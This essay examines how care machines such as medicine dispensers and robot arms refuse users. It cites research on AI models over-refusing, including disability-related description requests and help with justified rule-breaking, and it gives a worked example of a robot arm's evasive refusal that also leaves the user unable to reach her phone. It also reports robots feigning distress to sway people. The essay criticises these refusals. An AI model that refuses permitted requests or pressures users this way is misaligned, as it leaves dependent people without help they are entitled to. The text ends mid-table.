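In Finland, *Effect of robot for medication management on home care professionals' use of working time* (Kajander-Unkuri, Vaismoradi and colleagues, 2023) compared 64 home care clients who received a dispensing robot with 46 in an area without robots. Staff made 878 visits involving medicines to the first group over five days before the robots came, and 66 over five days two months afterwards, a drop from nearly three visits per person per day to about one per person in the whole period. Visits to the other group hardly changed,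 from 670 to 668.

Staff offered the robot only to people they thought could use it independently, which excluded those with poor eyesight or memory disorders. Clients could choose whether to have it. The trial was not randomised, and it measured staff time, so it can't show whether clients took more of their medicine or whether any wanted to refuse it.

Fewer visits help an overstretched service and are probably welcome to clients who don't want to wait in for a nurse. They also give nurses fewer chances to hear that a tablet is making somebody dizzy. One month after the robots arrived, staff recorded no time monitoring the effects of medicines in the robot group, though they had recorded very little before.

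*A Systematic Review on Pill and Medication Dispensers from a Human-Centered Perspective* (Gargioni, Fogli and Baroni, 2024) summarises an ethnographic study of a medicine-dispensing robot used by people with impaired memory in sparsely populated Finnish Lapland. Over five months, researchers interviewed and observed 11 people, including four nurses and five users aged 73 to 89, all of whom lived alone. The users found the robot easy to use once they had learned how, and with help from nurses and their own children, all were satisfied by the end. One concern was that the robot dispensed medicines only at fixed times.

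In such a remote place, a robot may be the only practical way to get help with every dose, so it's understandable that users were satisfied. But their satisfaction doesn't show that they could put off a dose when they wanted to, and five people are too few to estimate how often users would have wanted to.

The Norwegian interviews provide the best evidence about that wish, although most participants took their medicines from pill organisers or pre-packed bags. One relative's mother wanted the home care service to manage her medicines but still wanted to decide when to take them. Another participant, asked whether they had any influence over their medication, answered, "No, I just have to accept it". Olsen and colleagues excluded people with cognitive impairment and interviewed in one small municipality, so these views may not be typical.

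### What a locked compartment does

In the Finnish trial, if a client doesn't take a dose after several reminders, the robot locks and only home care staff can open it. In another part of Finland, clients have about three hours before the machine takes the medicine back and alerts the home care team, who phone or visit, according to Western Uusimaa Wellbeing Services County's *Automatic medicine dispenser brings freedom and security for those living at home* (2023).

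The service has a good reason for the alert: the client may have fallen. But a machine that detects only an untaken dose gives the same alarm whether a woman has fallen or has decided to skip a tablet. If she could press "no", the machine could sound the alarm only when she doesn't respond. The nurses would have fewer false alarms, and she would not get a phone call about a decision she has already made.

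Locking medicine away after three hours restricts delay more than refusal, since a client can always refuse by leaving the medicine where it is. A woman who meant to take her tablets after a long lunch finds at four o'clock that her delay has been treated as a refusal, and she has to ask a nurse for medicine that belongs to her. A three-hour limit for every medicine is also too crude, because some tablets can safely wait until evening, while many people with Parkinson's disease need theirs close to the exact time.

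To prevent a double dose, a dispenser has to hold back the next dose until enough time has passed since the client took the last one. It only has to lock away an untaken dose when taking it would be too close to the next one. The dispenser could therefore keep each dose available until the latest time the pharmacist considers safe, and let a client who is going out take the dose with her. Whether it should ever withhold a dose she knowingly requests outside those limits depends on when a system may refuse a request.

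Packaging also makes it harder to refuse a single medicine. Each bag in the Finnish robot holds all the medicines for one intake, so a client who wants to leave out one tablet has to find it among the others. Mertz and colleagues report that some users had trouble reading the print on such bags and several found them hard to open. A client who can't identify the tablet she objects to may leave the whole bag, including a medicine she wants. The dispenser could help by describing each tablet's colour and shape, or the pharmacy could pack a disputed medicine separately while she and her doctor discuss it.

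Someone who wants to avoid a pill dispenser's alarm can take out the bag of pills and throw it away. The dispenser will record the dose as taken, and her doctor may raise it because it doesn't seem to be working. Gargioni and colleagues describe a prototype that uses sensors to check whether people have taken their medication and guides them by voice if they haven't. It could help a person with dementia who means to swallow the pill but gets distracted, although its makers tested it on 20 university staff and students. If someone has decided against the pill, the same sensors would take away her only way to refuse in private. A "no" button would give her doctor a more accurate record without sensors to check whether she swallows.

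## Deciding when to refuse the user, and how

A machine needs a stronger justification for refusing a user's request than the user needs for refusing care. A woman who refuses a pill loses only its benefit, but if the machine refuses to bring her a drink, she stays thirsty until somebody else brings one. Some common justifications for refusing a user aren't strong enough.

### Five reasons for a refusal

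*"Sorry, I can't do that"* (Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, 2015) sets out what a robot should check before it accepts an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now, whether its role obliges it to obey this person, and whether the task would break a moral or social norm. In one demonstration, a person told a small robot on a table to walk forward. The robot declined because nothing would support it beyond the edge, but walked after the person promised to catch it. It also declined an order to switch off its obstacle detection because the person had no authority to give it.

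The promise changed the robot's answer by removing its reason for refusing. A dependent user can remove the reason for a refusal only if she knows what it is. Most refusals in daily care have one of five reasons, which this table applies to a robot arm whose user has asked for hot tea.

| Reason | Example | Does it justify a refusal? | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system cannot do it | The kettle is too heavy for the arm | Yes | The limit is physical, and no smaller version of the task would work |
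| It endangers others | A toddler is standing under the arm | Yes, while the danger lasts | Who is in danger, and from what |
| It endangers the user | The tea could scald her | Not by itself | The machine adds the risk, or the harm would be severe and she knew about the limit beforehand |
| A provider's rule forbids it | The maker bars drinks above 50°C | Only if the reason behind the rule does | What that reason is, and who wrote the rule |
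| The system is unsure | The microphone caught either "hot" or "not" | Only for long enough to ask | What it needs to find out |

A refusal is easy to accept when the device can't do the task, just as it is when a hired assistant with a bad back can't lift her employer. But a maker can disguise a choice as an inability. If a software update could remove a limit on a robotic arm, that limit is a rule the maker chose, and the buyer should ask why.

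Immediate danger to others is also a good reason to refuse, because independent living gives people authority only over their own lives. A toddler under the robotic arm justifies a pause until the toddler moves, but not a ban on hot drinks in every home with a child, since other parents make hot drinks at home too.

The danger to the user in this case is ordinary, since people drink hot tea every day and occasionally spill it. To justify a refusal, the maker would have to show something more, for example that the arm spills far more often than a human assistant does. If the user hasn't noticed that a lid is loose, the arm can tell her.

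Severe and permanent harm is the hardest case. Suppose a woman knowingly asks a locked dispenser for her evening heart tablet at noon. If taking it early would only make her feel unwell, the dispenser should warn her and release it, because anyone with a bottle of tablets can make that choice. If an early dose could kill her, the dispenser may hold it back on three conditions: a pharmacist set the limit for that medicine, she knew about the limit when she accepted the machine, and the dispenser connects her at once to somebody who can release the tablet. She may have a good reason for asking, such as having dropped her morning tablet down the sink.

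A provider's rule needs a reason from elsewhere in the table. For example, a ban on drinks above 50°C can stay if it protects bystanders. If it protects the user, the provider has to prove that she needs that protection. If it mainly protects the provider from lawsuits, the provider should say so, and a buyer can ask what it would cost to insure against the risk instead.

When the system is unsure whether to refuse a request, it is justified in asking the user a question. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the system should bring in a person, because leaving the request undecided all morning is in effect a refusal that the user hasn't been told about.

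### The same tea in two homes

Suppose Anil and Ruth both have weak hands and use the same model of robot arm, which the maker has barred from carrying drinks above 50°C. At 9:00 each of them asks for hot tea, and the arm refuses. Anil's brother is in the next room and brings him a cup in five minutes. Ruth's assistant has just left, the next one comes at 16:00, and nobody else has a key, so the same refusal leaves her waiting seven hours.

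To compare the wait with the risk, suppose the arm scalds its user once in every 1,000 hot drinks, and that Anil and Ruth would each put up with 300 hours of waiting for tea, spread over several years, to avoid one scald. Avoiding the risk from a single drink is then worth 18 minutes of waiting to each of them (300 hours divided by 1,000). A refusal makes Anil wait five minutes, which is less than that, but it makes Ruth wait 420 minutes, which is far more.

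A scald would also be worse for Ruth when she is alone, because nobody could help her cool the burn. Even if it were five times as bad, the risk in each cup would be worth 90 minutes, less than a quarter of her wait.

These figures are invented, and the software shouldn't do this calculation on anyone's behalf. Anil may well prefer to take the risk rather than bother his brother, and that is his decision. But the calculation shows why a maker who tests the software's limits only on people with a helper nearby will conclude that they cause little inconvenience. A limit that delays Anil by five minutes could leave Ruth without a hot drink every day she is alone.

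The arm can also offer a cooler drink, which is much better than refusing outright. Water at 60°C can burn skin badly in about five seconds, whereas at 50°C it takes minutes. Half a cup of strong tea at 90°C mixed with half a cup of water at 10°C immediately makes a full cup at 50°C. The arm could bring Ruth this tea in a cup with a lid and a straw without breaking its maker's rule. It would be less hot, but she would still get her drink. Refusing all drinks because one is too hot would put her at risk of the dehydration that some older people feared for Marie.

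If Ruth wants her tea hotter, an occupational therapist could test a heavier cup with her and agree to a higher temperature limit for that cup. The therapist might decide differently if Ruth had no feeling in her legs, because she might not notice a spill until it had burned her.

When a user has no alternative to the system, the maker has to prove more before it sets a limit, and somebody has to arrange a substitute if the limit stands. The system also needs a record of when she is alone. She can tell it, or the installer can enter the hours from the assessment of what she loses if the system stops, so it doesn't need a camera to count the people in her home.

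### What AI developers' rules promise

If a care product runs on a general AI model, the company that trained the model has its own rules about refusing. In 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a new description of the values it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, even if they may harm themselves. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern and should accept that the decision is theirs. Askell and Carlsmith also count it as a failure if Claude refuses a reasonable request because of unlikely harms, or quietly does a watered-down version of the task. By those standards, a robot arm running on Claude should bring the user the tea they asked for.

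However, companies that build products on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, also give it instructions and can restrict what it does for users. Claude should generally follow such a restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. A robot maker's ban on hot drinks would easily qualify.

Some protections apply by default, whatever the operator says. Claude should tell users what it can't help with "so they can seek assistance elsewhere", even if it can't say why. It should refer them to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector", which is open about not helping but need not give reasons.

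Prompt notice is some help to Ruth, because she can start phoning people at 9:01 instead of waiting for tea that isn't coming. But these protections don't entitle her to learn the reason for the rule or who set it, and they give her no way to get it changed and nowhere else to look. Seven hours without a drink wouldn't normally count as an emergency. Another passage might help her more, because it bars operators from using Claude to prevent users from getting help they urgently need. The model would have to judge whether a drink becomes urgent by early afternoon.

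Doctors who object on grounds of conscience have a stricter duty. *Personal beliefs and medical practice*, from Britain's General Medical Council, requires them to make sure the patient has enough information to arrange to see another doctor. If the patient can't practically arrange that, the doctor must make sure someone does so without delay. A care system that refuses a request could likewise contact a substitute if the user agrees and can't do it herself.

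Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response for all of them. This is a sensible way to think about misuse, but it can hide the people who lose most from a refusal. If 990 of the 1,000 have a helper nearby and wait five minutes each, they lose 82.5 hours in total. If the other ten are alone for seven hours each, they lose 70 hours, which is 46% of the waiting for 1% of the users. The exercise works better if the model first checks whether the user has said she is alone.

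OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. One of the revised Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

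The revision warns against paternalism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a model that undermines human agency by privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. Applied to Ruth's tea, this would mean that the arm can mention the risk of a scald but can't assume that on reflection she would rather have water.

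Mowshowitz also finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within whatever the developers leave open. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) explained that it gave developers so much latitude because it trusted that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". That argument depends on users being able to switch products, and Ruth can't quickly switch to another robot arm. OpenAI added that users can always go to its own products for a more transparent experience. Ruth could use ChatGPT to learn about the risks of hot tea, but she couldn't use it to get the tea.

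The 2025 version also tells the model to default to inaction when two of its most basic principles conflict. That is reasonable for a chat assistant, whose inaction usually does little harm, but it is a poor rule for a machine holding somebody halfway between a bed and a wheelchair. The same document tells a model that can't follow one instruction to say so and then try to follow the rest, which would work well in care.

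OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, said one section was meant to cover every reason the company intends its models to refuse. Makers of care systems should publish such a list for each product, including the limits they have added themselves. Ruth could then find out that the arm won't carry hot drinks before she accepts it.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so a buyer should test the finished product with the requests its user is likely to make.

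### Evidence on refusals by AI models

In 2023 Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, tested an AI image describer built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that July that Jonathan Mosen, a blind user, had enjoyed hearing what people in pictures looked like. Then the app stopped describing faces and told him it had hidden them for privacy reasons. OpenAI worried that the model would identify strangers or make biased remarks about people's looks.

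By September OpenAI had narrowed the limit. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reported that blind users wanted to know what the people they met looked like, and that the app could now describe faces without naming anyone. The original limit had treated describing a person and identifying them as the same request. Naming a stranger from a photograph can endanger the stranger, whereas saying that he has a beard tells a blind person only what everyone else in the room can see. The testers also had a well-known organisation to speak for them, which few users of a care product have.

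Mentioning disability can itself cause a model to refuse. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) tested 15 models by asking them to describe 200 computer-generated pictures of people at work or at leisure. Each picture was used with one neutral prompt and nine others, each adding that the person might have a certain kind of disability. When the prompt mentioned a disability, GPT-4o wholly or partly declined to give a meaningful description in 41.67% of cases and Mistral-Small-3.1 in 34.83%. Seven of the 15 models did so less than 1% of the time. Refusals were most common for developmental and mental health conditions and very rare for impaired sight or hearing.

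Some of those refusals were defensible, because nobody can tell from a photograph of a woman at a desk whether she has a mental illness. Many of the models that did answer made things up, such as reading anxiety into a tidy office. GPT-4o, which refused most, added unsupported interpretations in only 2.72% of cases, compared with 94.28% for Gemma-3-4B. But a model can make up less without refusing. With a corrective prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused, and its rate of unsupported interpretations fell from 39.06% to 4%. The same prompt nearly eliminated refusals by Mistral-Small-3.1, barely changed GPT-4o's refusal rate, and raised GPT-4o-Mini's from 22.28% to 40.89%. A maker who fixes refusals in one model therefore has to test again after switching to another.

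This audit tested models on pictures of disabled people, and no blind users took part. The results suggest that a blind man might get no answer if he asked what his friend with Down's syndrome was doing in a photograph, but we can't tell from them how often this happens. Companies have since replaced several of the models.

Models are also reluctant to help people get around unfair rules, which matters to a user whose problem is a rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested models on 1,290 requests written with the help of an AI model. In most of them, someone wants to evade a rule that is unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by a body with no right to do so, or has a compelling reason to break a sound rule. A control group of requests concerned fair rules. The 18 model versions tested declined to give usable help with 75.4% of the requests where breaking the rule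 was justified. They declined 59.6% even when those requests didn't call for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself.

In 57.5% of the justified cases, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but they usually still declined to help. Pattison and colleagues counted a sympathetic answer that pointed to legal channels as declining, because the user still couldn't do what she had asked. This standard is strict, since a good referral is sometimes the best available help. But a referral is much less useful to someone who needs her medicine today and whose care agency lets only its staff open her dispenser.

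The most restrictive model helped with 7.7% of requests for justified rule-breaking, and the most permissive helped with 58%. Someone who can switch between chat assistants might eventually find one that helps, but a user whose reading app or robot runs on a single model gets only that model's answer.

### How a robot should word it

Experiments on robots that refuse have mostly concerned orders to do something wrong. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014), Briggs and Scheutz had people order a small robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it had just built. Some of the robots protested and acted distressed. Everyone whose robot didn't protest had it knock the tower down, but some people whose robot protested left the tower standing.

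A robot can change people's minds by appearing upset. That is a reason to keep such displays out of care, because a machine has no feelings about carrying tea, and a user shouldn't have to deal with its apparent distress to get a drink.

*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) examined how blunt a refusal should be. When a robot's reply was too mild or too harsh for the seriousness of the order, people found it inappropriately polite, direct or harsh, and liked it less. The researchers concluded that the force of a refusal should match how wrong the request is. Ruth has done nothing wrong by asking for tea, so a neutral fact such as "I can't carry drinks above 50 degrees" is better than a remark about making safe choices.

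A robot that asks a clarifying question can also imply that it is willing to carry out a harmful order. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, found that people judged a wrong act more acceptable after a robot had asked for clarification about the order. If someone tells a robot to put a hot pan on the floor beside a baby and it asks which pan, it seems to have agreed. It should first say that it won't put a hot pan there.

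The participants in these experiments didn't depend on the robots, and a user who does may care less about how tactfully a robot refuses than about what happens to her next.

### A bad refusal and a good one

Ruth asks for hot tea. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," the robotic arm replies. She asks why. "Your safety is important to me," it says. "Is there anything else I can do for you?" It has stopped halfway across her lap, so she can't reach her phone. When she asks again, it repeats its first reply.

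In a better version, the arm says, "I can't carry drinks above 50 degrees. The manufacturer set that limit because I sometimes spill. I can bring you tea at 50 degrees now, in the cup with the lid." Ruth accepts but asks for hotter tea in future. The arm brings the cup, puts the straw where she can reach it and folds itself away from her lap. "I've asked the support team about a higher limit for you," it says. "They'll answer by noon. You can say 'call support' if you'd rather talk to someone now."

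The second refusal has six parts that the first one lacks:

1. It says at once exactly what the system won't do.
2. It names the reason and who set the rule.
3. It does the part of the task that is safe.
4. It leaves the user in a safe position.
5. It offers a next step with a time.
6. It lets her appeal.

Speed matters because a refusal can do much more harm if it comes even a few minutes later. If Ruth had heard at 8:55 that the arm wouldn't bring hot tea, her assistant could have made it before leaving. The system could help by letting her go through the day's requests while the assistant is still there.

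When a robotic arm refuses to make a cup of tea, the reason it gives has to be specific enough for the user to act on. "For safety reasons" gives her nothing to correct, but if she knows the arm stopped because a toddler was nearby, she can ask somebody to take him out of the kitchen. Companies sometimes withhold reasons so that people can't use them to get around a safeguard against serious crime, but that argument seldom applies to tasks like making tea. The refusal should also name whoever set the rule, so that she knows whether to call the manufacturer, her therapist or the relative who chose the settings.

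A safe position is most important when a machine refuses partway through a task. If a hoist detects a fault while its user is hanging in the sling, it should lower her rather than stop, unless lowering her would be dangerous. The designer should have the hoist check for reasons to refuse before it lifts anybody, and give it a safe way to finish or reverse the lift if something changes.

Finally, the response time given in the next step has to be one the support team usually meets. If the team takes two days to answer, the arm should say two days, so she can make other arrangements.

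### When an appeal should change the answer

Makers may object that easier appeals would weaken the limits that do protect people, since a user could insist until the model complied or invent a story that it couldn't check. The worry is reasonable, and making models more willing to help would not by itself address it. In the study by Pattison and colleagues, Grok-4 helped the most with justified rule-breaking, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests to evade fair rules, compared with an average of 4.2% for all the models.

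An appeal differs from general leniency because someone examines the particular case. Suppose a manufacturer's systems refuse 1,000 requests, of which 800 were harmless and 200 would have hurt someone. If every user appeals and the reviewers are right 95% of the time, they reverse 760 needless refusals and wrongly allow ten dangerous requests. That is worthwhile if allowing a dangerous request is less than 76 times as bad as a needless refusal. This is probably true of serving lukewarm tea, but not of carrying boiling oil past a child.

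The limits therefore need different kinds of appeal. When the risk falls on the user and the harm would be minor, her own confirmation should be enough. When the risk to her is severe, a pharmacist or therapist who can check the facts should answer her appeal quickly. When other people are in danger, the limit should stay in place during the appeal and be lifted only if the danger changes. Repeating a request shouldn't be enough to change the system's answer, just as a robot's repeated reminders shouldn't wear down a user. The answer should change only if she gives new information or a different person reviews the case. If the reviewer also refuses, she may need a formal appeal to someone outside the company.

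Refusing all appeals doesn't keep a limit intact either, because people can work around it, as insulin pump users do when they enter imaginary meals. If Ruth can't get hot tea from the arm, she may try to lift the kettle herself with her weak hands, with nobody there until 16:00. The maker would record no spills by the arm and conclude that the limit was working. If she could appeal, the maker would at least learn that she wanted the tea, and if reviewers kept overturning the same limit, the maker would have good reason to change it for everyone.

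## When family, carers or clinicians disagree with the user

Ruth's dispute over hot tea is with a manufacturer, but other users have to argue with people who love them and can enter their homes. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) describes a hypothetical case of this kind. María has had a stroke that left her with poor memory, sight and balance. She lives alone and refuses both a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew lives several hours away and fears she will have another stroke. He offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she finds it unnecessary and insists that she can take care of herself.

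In Ghosh and colleagues' view, it would be paternalistic for Matthew to impose the robot on his mother, or for the robot to send any alert without her consent. They use the term "ableist paternalism" for help given only because someone is disabled, on the assumption that disabled people need to be saved or tutored. Matthew's worry may be different, since a second stroke is a specific danger. He could check by asking whether he would want the same alerts if his mother had the same risk but could see and walk well. But imposing the robot would be paternalistic even if he isn't prejudiced.

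### Three levels, and a question left open

Ghosh and colleagues look for paternalism at three levels. The first is unequal power between the people involved. Matthew may be paying for the robot, and a doctor's opinion of María's safety may count for more than her own. The second is the design process, in which engineers, clinicians and funders decide what benefit the robot should provide and how. If they define the benefit as "fewer emergencies", the robot will report on María before anyone has asked what she wants. The third is the interaction, when the robot nags her or sends the alert. The levels affect each other, so a robot that treats María politely can still carry out a plan she had no part in.

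The researchers recommend that María and Matthew decide together, but leave open what should happen if the two can't agree and whether María's clinician has a say. They accept that good care sometimes means overriding someone, for instance when a person with dementia is in danger. They plan to give designers a checklist of questions instead of general recommendations. A checklist would make the reasons for a decision explicit, but whoever installs the robot would still need to know whether to enter Matthew's number.

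These disagreements are predictable. In *What a healthcare worker wants, what a disabled person needs*, Jayaraman, Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues (2024) asked 13 people in the United States and Mexico to design a robot. The five with dementia or mild cognitive impairment mostly wanted help with loneliness, memory and learning new things. One wanted a machine that "helps me to make decisions" without thinking for them. The eight care professionals mostly wanted help with care, and one suggested that the robot phone the family when somebody wanders off. The groups are tiny, but they show how a team that consulted only professionals could build a robot that works well but serves the wrong purpose. The paper makes no specific recommendation about whose view should come first.

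### Who may instruct the machine

An instruction right is the authority to give the system instructions it must follow on a particular matter. Six parties commonly claim such a right. The limits in this table follow from the working rules of independent living, and local law may change them.

| Party | Basis of the claim | Can normally decide | Needs the user's agreement for |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Her body, her home, her day | Anything the other rows don't limit | (not applicable) |
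| Relative | Her permission, a legal document, or the unpaid work they do | What they themselves will do | Her routine, and any report about her |
| Care provider | Its contract and its duties to her and its staff | How its staff work | Replacing visits with monitoring |
| Clinician | Professional knowledge | What to prescribe, and the safe limits of a treatment | Giving the treatment, and reminders about it |
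| Payer | Money | What it funds | Data beyond proof that the product works |
| Maker | Knowledge of the machine | Limits that prevent malfunction | Using her data for anything else |

Care providers often have effective control because they choose and configure the equipment. Eshleman writes in *Technology-Enabled Care Is Not Enough* that British care organisations typically introduce technology for their own operational needs, such as automating medication reminders, flagging risks or reducing visits. Eshleman wrote the paper for Leonard Cheshire, the charity that ran Le Court, and supports this claim more with argument than with figures, but the claim is consistent with the Finnish dispenser trial, which measured staff time. A provider can save time and also give people more control. Angela, a Leonard Cheshire resident, used to wait for staff to help with simple tasks and now controls her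 lights, television and fan by voice. A buyer can tell which aim has priority by asking the provider what it will measure after six months.

*Reframing Robots for Care* (Tanqueray, 2026) reviewed research on robots in health care and found that researchers generally overlooked family carers, yet expected to rely on them for successful deployment. Somebody has to charge the robot, restart it and answer its alerts. Some family carers are under 18, so a provider that lists "family" as the emergency contact could be making a 14-year-old responsible for answering alerts at night.

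The parties can rank their claims openly in six steps:

1. List the matters in dispute separately. "The robot" is too broad, but "a fall alert to Matthew" is something people can accept or refuse.
2. For each matter, write down who bears the result. The user decides unless a substantial part of it falls on somebody else.
3. Ask everyone else who wants a say to state what they want, what gives them the authority, and what harm they expect.
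4. Ask the user for her view when the others are out of the room, with whatever help she needs to express it.
5. Write down who decides, who only advises, and what happens if they disagree.
6. Enter the result in the machine, show the user who gave each instruction, and set a date to review it.

Step 5 needs a rule for deadlock. If the user can make the decision, her answer stands. If there is real doubt that she can, the machine should use the least intrusive setting that keeps her safe until someone with the authority to decide has reviewed the case.

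Under this procedure, María doesn't get the robot unless she changes her mind. She may die of a stroke that an alert would have caught, and Matthew will have to live with that possibility. But the decision is hers, like the decision to refuse the nurse. He may tell her once, plainly, how frightened he is. He decides what he himself will do, so he can decline to be on call at night, but he may not threaten to stop visiting unless she accepts the robot. Listing the matters separately may reveal something they can agree on. María objects to alerts "every time something happens", but she might accept a button she presses herself.

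### When the law lets somebody else decide

Legal capacity is the law's recognition that a person has rights and can exercise them, for example by signing a contract or refusing an operation. Mental capacity is the ability to make a decision. Many legal systems remove some of a person's legal capacity when she lacks mental capacity. Article 12 of the UN disability convention guarantees disabled people equal legal capacity and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. *General Comment No. 1 on Equal Recognition Before the Law*, the UN committee's guidance on the article, reaffirms that an impairment "must never be grounds for denying legal capacity". The committee wants states to replace decisions made on people's behalf with supported decision-making. If nobody can find out what a person wants, even after great effort, the people around her should follow the best interpretation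 of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her best interests.

England and Wales allow best-interests decisions under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* summarises the Act's principles. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes that she doesn't, and must take all practicable steps to help her decide. Making an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that she lacks capacity. If she lacks capacity even with help, others may decide for her, in her best interests and with as little restriction as possible. They can't simply do what they think is good for her. Care England, which represents care providers, advises them to give as much weight as they can to her wishes and feelings, to avoid assumptions based on age, appearance or diagnosis, and to consider whether the decision can wait until she can make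 it herself.

Being María's son doesn't give Matthew authority over her care under English law. If she had appointed him as her attorney for health and welfare, he could make only the decisions she lacked the capacity to make, and he would have to take account of the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*. An installer who hears "I have power of attorney" should ask to see the document and find out whether María can make this decision herself.

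Supporters of the committee's position argue that best-interests laws apply almost entirely to disabled people, because nobody assesses a healthy man who makes a foolish investment. They also argue that people who can overrule someone have less reason to spend an hour helping her explain herself. Defenders of laws like the English one reply that someone has to decide for a woman who is unconscious or can't understand that the cooker is on. They add that a "supporter" who interprets her will may quietly substitute their own, with less scrutiny than an open best-interests decision. Canada and Australia ratified the convention while stating that they would keep some substitute decision-making.

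The defenders are right that people can control someone while claiming to interpret her wishes, but a decision made openly can also be wrong. Suppose a second stroke left María unable to understand what the alerts do. Under a best-interests standard, Matthew and her care team could weigh her earlier dislike of the robot against the danger and install it anyway. Under the committee's approach, they would ask what she would want. She refused the robot, but she also refused to leave home, so if she could stay there only with the robot, the two approaches might lead to the same decision. Both require people to help her decide before anyone decides for her, so a maker can build that help into the product wherever it is sold. For example, a machine can offer two choices at a time, repeat an explanation as often as she needs and ask when she is most alert.

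### What changed in June 2026

In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), seven UK Supreme Court justices unanimously changed the test for when care deprives someone of their liberty. Human rights law permits a deprivation of liberty only with safeguards, including access to a court. Since 2014, courts had asked whether a person who lacked capacity to decide her living arrangements was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. They must now consider her whole situation, including the type and purpose of the restrictions, how normal the setting is, and whether she objects.

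The court also distinguished legal capacity from what it called valid consent. A person may lack the legal capacity to decide where she lives but still know whether she is happy there. If she can communicate that, she may be able to give or withhold valid consent to confinement. If there is serious doubt about whether she consents, nobody should infer that she does.

Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, argues that the ruling may permit a violation of the ancient guarantee against detention except by the law of the land. Disability charities reacted with alarm, according to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*. The old test triggered a process with two independent assessors, a representative and a route to court, which fewer people will now get. Crofton-Martin (2026), in *What's next for mental capacity?*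 for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, replies that staff must still assess capacity properly, decide in people's best interests and keep restrictions necessary and proportionate. Those duties matter, but they don't require an outsider to come into the home and check that staff are meeting them.

The law is still developing. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post- AGNI case tracker* (2026), the lower courts had given a growing number of judgments by early November, most of them specific to their own facts. *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) describes one in which a judge considered what the right to private life requires for twin sisters who were not deprived of their liberty. Parliament passed a replacement for the safeguards in 2019, but it has not come into force.

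The ruling makes objections more important as evidence, including those made to a machine. Government guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), lists trying to leave, refusing care and pushing staff away as possible objections. It warns that compliance isn't the same as consent, because a person may be sedated, afraid or anxious not to be a burden. A woman who turns away from a feeding robot, or tries a door that software has locked, may also be objecting. If a robot talks her back from the door ten times, it should record that she tried to leave rather than log ten successes, because an assessor needs to know about the attempts.

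The ruling is about confinement, so carers can't use it to treat a contented expression as permission for a bathroom camera. A person's disability doesn't excuse every restriction either, because the court distinguished limits that come from a person's own condition from those that others impose. If software stops a woman's wheelchair at the garden gate, whoever set the boundary has imposed the limit, even though she couldn't have walked through the gate anyway.

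### Dementia, then and now

Compassion in Dying, a British charity, explains that someone with advanced dementia may be able to decide what to eat that day but not whether to refuse resuscitation. A system with a single "lacks capacity" setting would take away the choice of food because the person can't make the decision about resuscitation. Makers should instead limit any transfer of authority to one matter, name the person who made the assessment, and set an end date. Carers in the focus groups about Marie gave less weight to the choices of people with cognitive impairment in general, and a single setting would make the system do the same.

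Disagreement alone is poor evidence that someone lacks capacity. Suppose 1,000 people use a dispenser, and 50 of them can't make decisions about their tablets. One morning, 30% of those 50 refuse their dose, as do 10% of everyone else. That makes 15 refusals from the first group and 95 from the second, so 86% of the refusals come from people who can decide for themselves. The other 35 people who can't decide take their tablets without protest, and a system that checks only for disagreement would miss them.

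The system may report what it observed to whomever the user has chosen, for example that he asked the same question four times in ten minutes. It should leave the conclusion to a person who can talk to him, find out whether his hearing aid is in, and check for an infection or a new medicine.

When a user can no longer explain themselves, their earlier wishes are useful evidence. NICE, which issues health and care guidance in England, recommends recording past and present wishes where different services can see and update them. In England, doctors are legally required to follow a valid advance decision to refuse a particular treatment if it applies to the situation, but they only have to consider a general statement of wishes.

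It is hard to decide what to do when a person's present objection conflicts with an earlier wish. Suppose Joan, soon after being diagnosed with dementia, writes that she wants help to wash every day because she would hate to smell. Four years later she pushes the robotic washing arm away. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the values a person held while competent should govern, since they shaped her whole life. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that people can't foresee what life with dementia will be like, and that we have to care for the person who is frightened now.

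Dworkin's argument is a good reason to keep offering Joan a wash, but not for a machine to force one on her. When she asked for help, she probably didn't imagine a robot holding her still. The machine can use her earlier wish to decide what to offer, but it should follow her present objection in anything it does to her body.

| Earlier wish | What happens now | What the machine does at once | What people then work out |
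|---|---|---|---|
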